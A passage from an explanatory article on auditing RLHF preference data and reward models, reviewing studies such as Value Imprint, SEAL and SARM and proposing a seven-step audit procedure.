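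Buyl and colleagues used these reward models to train language models, whose priorities ended up no closer to the annotators'. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3's discrepancy was 69.0 per cent before this training and 71.2 per cent after. The researchers conclude that RLHF may not transfer people's priorities from the reward model to the language model. But they measured the language models' priorities by asking them which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write high-scoring responses. A model could learn to write what annotators wanted without becoming a better judge of other responses. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3 also opposed the consensus more often than random guessing would have, so it may have been unable to do the task.

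When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, human labels most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech had the lowest priority, and no principle won every conflict. Buyl and colleagues object that free speech, a fundamental right, ranked below an operational guideline such as "be helpful". But a low ranking was likely even if every annotator valued free speech highly, because these annotators had been comparing responses for harm, and the free speech principle Buyl and colleagues used forbids censorship even of "potentially harmful or offensive content".

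### Whether the labels were really arbitrary

The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so "arbitrary" is too strong for these departures. An annotator comparing responses for harm had no reason to follow a consensus based on helpfulness.

PKU-SafeRLHF gives direct evidence that the question annotators are asked affects how often their labels conflict with the principles. Its annotators labelled helpfulness and safety separately and also gave an overall preference. Against the same 21 principles, the safety labels opposed the consensus 14.0 per cent of the time and the helpfulness labels 20.0 per cent. Fewer of the principles addressed helpfulness, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that annotators labelled it less carefully.

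*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which approaches alignment through theories of interpretation, suggests describing such departures as misreading or ignoring the principles. That description fits only if the annotators were given the principles. In some projects, departing from a list of principles isn't an error. For example, annotators for the Community Alignment dataset were told to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

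Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle and was also one of the systems under audit, so its arbitrariness of under 1 per cent mostly shows that it agreed with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this. GPT-4o's mistakes would also affect the other figures. If it picked the wrong response as the consensus choice in 10 per cent of pairs, independently of the human labels, a true arbitrariness of about 24 per cent would appear as 28.9 per cent.

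In one published example, a doubtful judgement changed a pair's group. A user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One response is about inequality of opportunity, and the other is about whether a social hierarchy is really natural. GPT-4o labelled five principles, including human equality, as favouring the first response, and "avoid professional advice" as favouring the second, though neither response gives professional advice. Each pair receives 21 such votes, and without this one the pair would have been classed as a consensus.

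Low arbitrariness wouldn't prove that annotators had followed the principles either, because they can choose the same label for unrelated or even conflicting reasons, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) stresses.

These objections apply mainly to the figures, not the method. An auditor with the annotators' actual guidelines and a judge that people had checked could learn a lot from the same formulas.

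### Counting the values in a dataset

An earlier method skips the comparison between responses and counts which values appear in the data. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, searched philosophy, ethics and technology journals for papers on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories:

- information seeking
- wisdom and knowledge
- duty and accountability
- civility and tolerance
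- empathy and helpfulness
- well-being and peace
- justice, human rights and animal rights

Five researchers then assigned one of these values to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF. In a trial on 200 conversations, they agreed closely (Krippendorff's α = 0.85). They used the labels to train a small language model, RoBERTa, as a classifier and applied it to three whole datasets. It was about 80 per cent accurate, and people who checked 500 of its classifications accepted 84 per cent. It did worst on empathy and well-being, which had few examples.

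| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets emphasise useful information and under-represent social and civic values. This helps developers see what the data covers. If only 1.76 per cent of conversations concern justice, a reward model will have few examples of how people judge responses about justice.

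The first two columns show that chosen and rejected responses have almost identical shares of every value in the table, so the count isn't evidence of what annotators preferred. Reversing every label in HH-RLHF would swap these two columns and barely change the result.

One reason is that the categories largely describe the topic of a conversation. In one example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests calling women "Wombo". The researchers put this conversation in the civility and tolerance category, though they noted that the reply was unethical. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, about 100 words, of each conversation. In longer conversations, it probably never read the final reply, which is the only part that differs between the chosen and rejected versions.

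For WebGPT, the researchers classified only the first answer in each pair, whether or not people had preferred it. Their Alpaca data had only one answer per instruction, so there was no choice between answers to examine.

Later work by Buyl and colleagues and by Movva and colleagues also audits the values in datasets, but it measures preferences rather than topics. Buyl and colleagues build on *Value Imprint* and ask which principle takes priority when two conflict. Neither result contradicts the finding that justice is a rare subject in these datasets.

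### Measuring what a reward model rewards

Even when labels follow the principles, the reward model may not. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early way to audit the reward model's scores directly. It used GPT-4 Turbo to tag each response in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features, which a model might learn by accident.

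They then fitted a regression to the scores:

score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

Each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α varies by prompt. The coefficient β, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same.

The researchers compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first was trained on three datasets, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. Harmlessness lowered the first model's scores by 0.85 points and raised the second's by 2.09, a substantial effect given that the second model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second. Training on HH-RLHF therefore seems to have taught the model to reward harmlessness and to give less weight to eloquence.

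The division into target and spoiler features needs care, because the 17 "spoilers" include breaking someone's privacy, which Anthropic would surely have wanted a model to penalise. The researchers' tags also left out length, the best-known spurious feature, so the regression could not detect a preference for long answers.

### Where the reward model departs from its labels

Revel and colleagues use the term "alignment resistance" for cases where a trained reward model scores the rejected response higher. This happened in 26 per cent of all pairs. (The abstract applies the figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people, but the results show that it covers the whole dataset.) The table shows how each pair changed between the two models.

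| Model without HH-RLHF | Model with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | Matched the label | 48% | 86% |
| Opposed the label | Matched the label | 26% | 74% |
| Opposed the label | Opposed the label | 18% | 34% |
| Matched the label | Opposed the label | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo's preference here comes from its tags for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column covers only pairs whose responses it tagged differently, because it gave both responses the same tags in the other 73 per cent of pairs.

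When the reward model persistently disagreed with a label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Some of those labels may have been wrong, and Revel and colleagues say noise in the data is a likely cause of much of the resistance. But their rule for combining the tags also created some disagreement. If one response was helpful but harmful and the other was harmless but unhelpful, the rule favoured the helpful one, whereas crowdworkers judging harmlessness had been asked the opposite question.

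A second audit supports the idea that some of the resistance is desirable. The "most downloaded" reward model that Buyl and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF is the same OpenAssistant model that had trained on that data. Its preferences went against a consensus of their principles 21.0 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for the human labels. So some of the model's disagreements with the labels bring it closer to the written principles. But the two audits aren't fully independent, because both used a GPT-4 model to judge what the principles required.

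Revel and colleagues also tested whether changes in style affected the scores. They had Mistral 7B, a small language model, reword 1 per cent of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's rate of agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Of the five features they checked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13 per cent when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12 per cent when the rejected one became more positive.

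The sentiment result depends on unreliable tags. When the researchers had two other language models tag a sample, their tags matched GPT-4 Turbo's well for harmlessness but barely for sentiment and eloquence. The harmlessness finding is more secure, and it agrees with Movva and colleagues' later result that annotators in Anthropic's data penalised responses that went along with violent or illegal requests.

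### A reward model with a readable score

A regression estimates what a reward model might be rewarding without examining its internals. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score anyone can break down exactly. Like Movva and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, but applied it to a language model's internal activity instead of to differences between responses.

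They first trained the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of Llama 3, using about 50 million passages of ordinary text. It converts that activity into a long list of features, only a small fraction of which are active for any response. The researchers then removed the language model's later layers and computed the reward directly from the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and wᵢ is its weight. Training used ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss, so it required no extra labels. The score gap between two responses is also a sum, with each feature contributing wᵢ(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)). If A led by 2 points in the warfarin pair, an auditor could see whether most of the lead came from a feature for medical warnings or one for plain wording.

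To find out what the features represented, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each one from passages that activated it. A feature described as "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight, and one described as "calculations and programming" had a positive weight. These descriptions can make a feature sound better than it is. The positively weighted feature "ethical considerations" was active for a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also for "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". An auditor who read only the description might think the model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding a polite ending.

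The descriptions can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed while they trained the reward model, but still adjusted the layers that feed into the autoencoder. A feature that represented one thing in ordinary text could therefore represent something else afterward, so auditors should describe the features again after any further training.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and stayed much the same for everything else. Because the score is a sum, changing a weight affects every response in which the feature is active, so these results show that the feature was active mainly where it should have been.

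The readable design did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized one lowered the score to 68.4.

Inspecting the reward model does not check the last stage of training. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders on the finished language model. They trained simple predictors, called probes, to use the model's internal activity to estimate what feedback a text would have received, then compared the estimates with the true feedback. A large difference would suggest that the language model had learned something other than what its training rewarded.

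### An audit in seven steps

An audit should settle what the labels were for before it measures anything, and should check the labels before blaming the reward model.

1. **Find out what annotators had to do.** Collect the question they answered, the version of the guidelines they had, and any statement of whose judgement the labels should carry. If they had to give their own opinions, as in Community Alignment, the audit can describe their priorities but can't call a departure an error. If no guidelines survive, the results justify changing how the developer describes the data, but not the labels.

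2. **Write the list of principles.** Begin with the guidelines, including any order of priority. *Beyond Preferences* distinguishes general principles, which people hold before seeing any output, from contextual ones, which come from experience with a particular model. A list needs both, because stakeholders may not think to forbid padding until they have read a padded answer. The people whose intent the labels should reflect must approve the additions.

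3. **Check the judge.** Draw a random sample of pairs with their individual labels, ties and any rationales. Have a language model judge each pair against each principle, in both orders, with "neither" as an option. It should not be a model that the audit will also assess. People who know the subject should judge some of the same pairs without seeing the labels or the model's answers. If they often disagree with the model about a principle, reword the principle or replace the judge before going further.

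4. **Sort the pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference.** Widespread indifference suggests that the list is missing something, and the methods for inferring principles can propose candidates. Frequent conflict is a reason to state priorities in the guidelines.

5. **Review labels that oppose a consensus.** The sample should contain at least 200 consensus pairs, which would give an arbitrariness near 29 per cent a margin of error of about six points either way. Where there is a rationale, check it against the choice, as Tamber and colleagues did, to help separate slips from considered choices. Then have a second annotator judge the pair without seeing the first label. A slip justifies relabelling that pair. A repeated misunderstanding justifies clearer guidelines and relabelling every pair it affects. If annotators had a good reason that the list omits, change the list. Models of individual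 annotators' rules can show who departs from the guidelines in the same way.

6. **Compare priorities in conflicts.** Calculate how often each principle wins, and compare the result with the stated priorities. If accuracy should always beat warmth in medical answers but wins only 60 per cent of the time, the developer should retrain the annotators and relabel those pairs. If the guidelines set no priority, the labels can't be wrong on this point, and stakeholders have to choose one.

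7. **Test the reward model on new conflict cases.** A random sample won't contain enough of them. Twenty-one principles form 210 possible pairings, and 1,000 random pairs would include only 150 to 200 conflicts. The developer should write cases for the conflicts that matter most, such as a short, accurate answer against a long, comforting one, and include versions in which the long answer is the accurate one. People with the authority to settle each conflict should label these cases, and nobody should use them for training.

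The last step gives a result for the reward model, which the auditor can compare with her findings on the labels for the same conflict.

| Labels follow the stated priority | Reward model follows it | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No change for this conflict |
| Yes | No | More conflict pairs or ties in training, or a different reward model; leave the annotators alone |
| No | No | Correct the guidelines or labels first, then retrain |
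| No | Yes | Relabel before the next round of training; don't retrain the model to match the current labels |

In the second case, the auditor also needs to find out what the reward model is rewarding instead. A regression like the one in *SEAL* can suggest candidate features, and a model like SARM can show which features contributed to each wrong score. The auditor should test each candidate by editing responses so that only that feature changes. If the score changes, the developer can add training pairs that separate the feature from the intended principle or, in a model like SARM, reduce the feature's weight. Either correction could create a new fault, so the next test needs conflict cases that the developer didn't use to make it.
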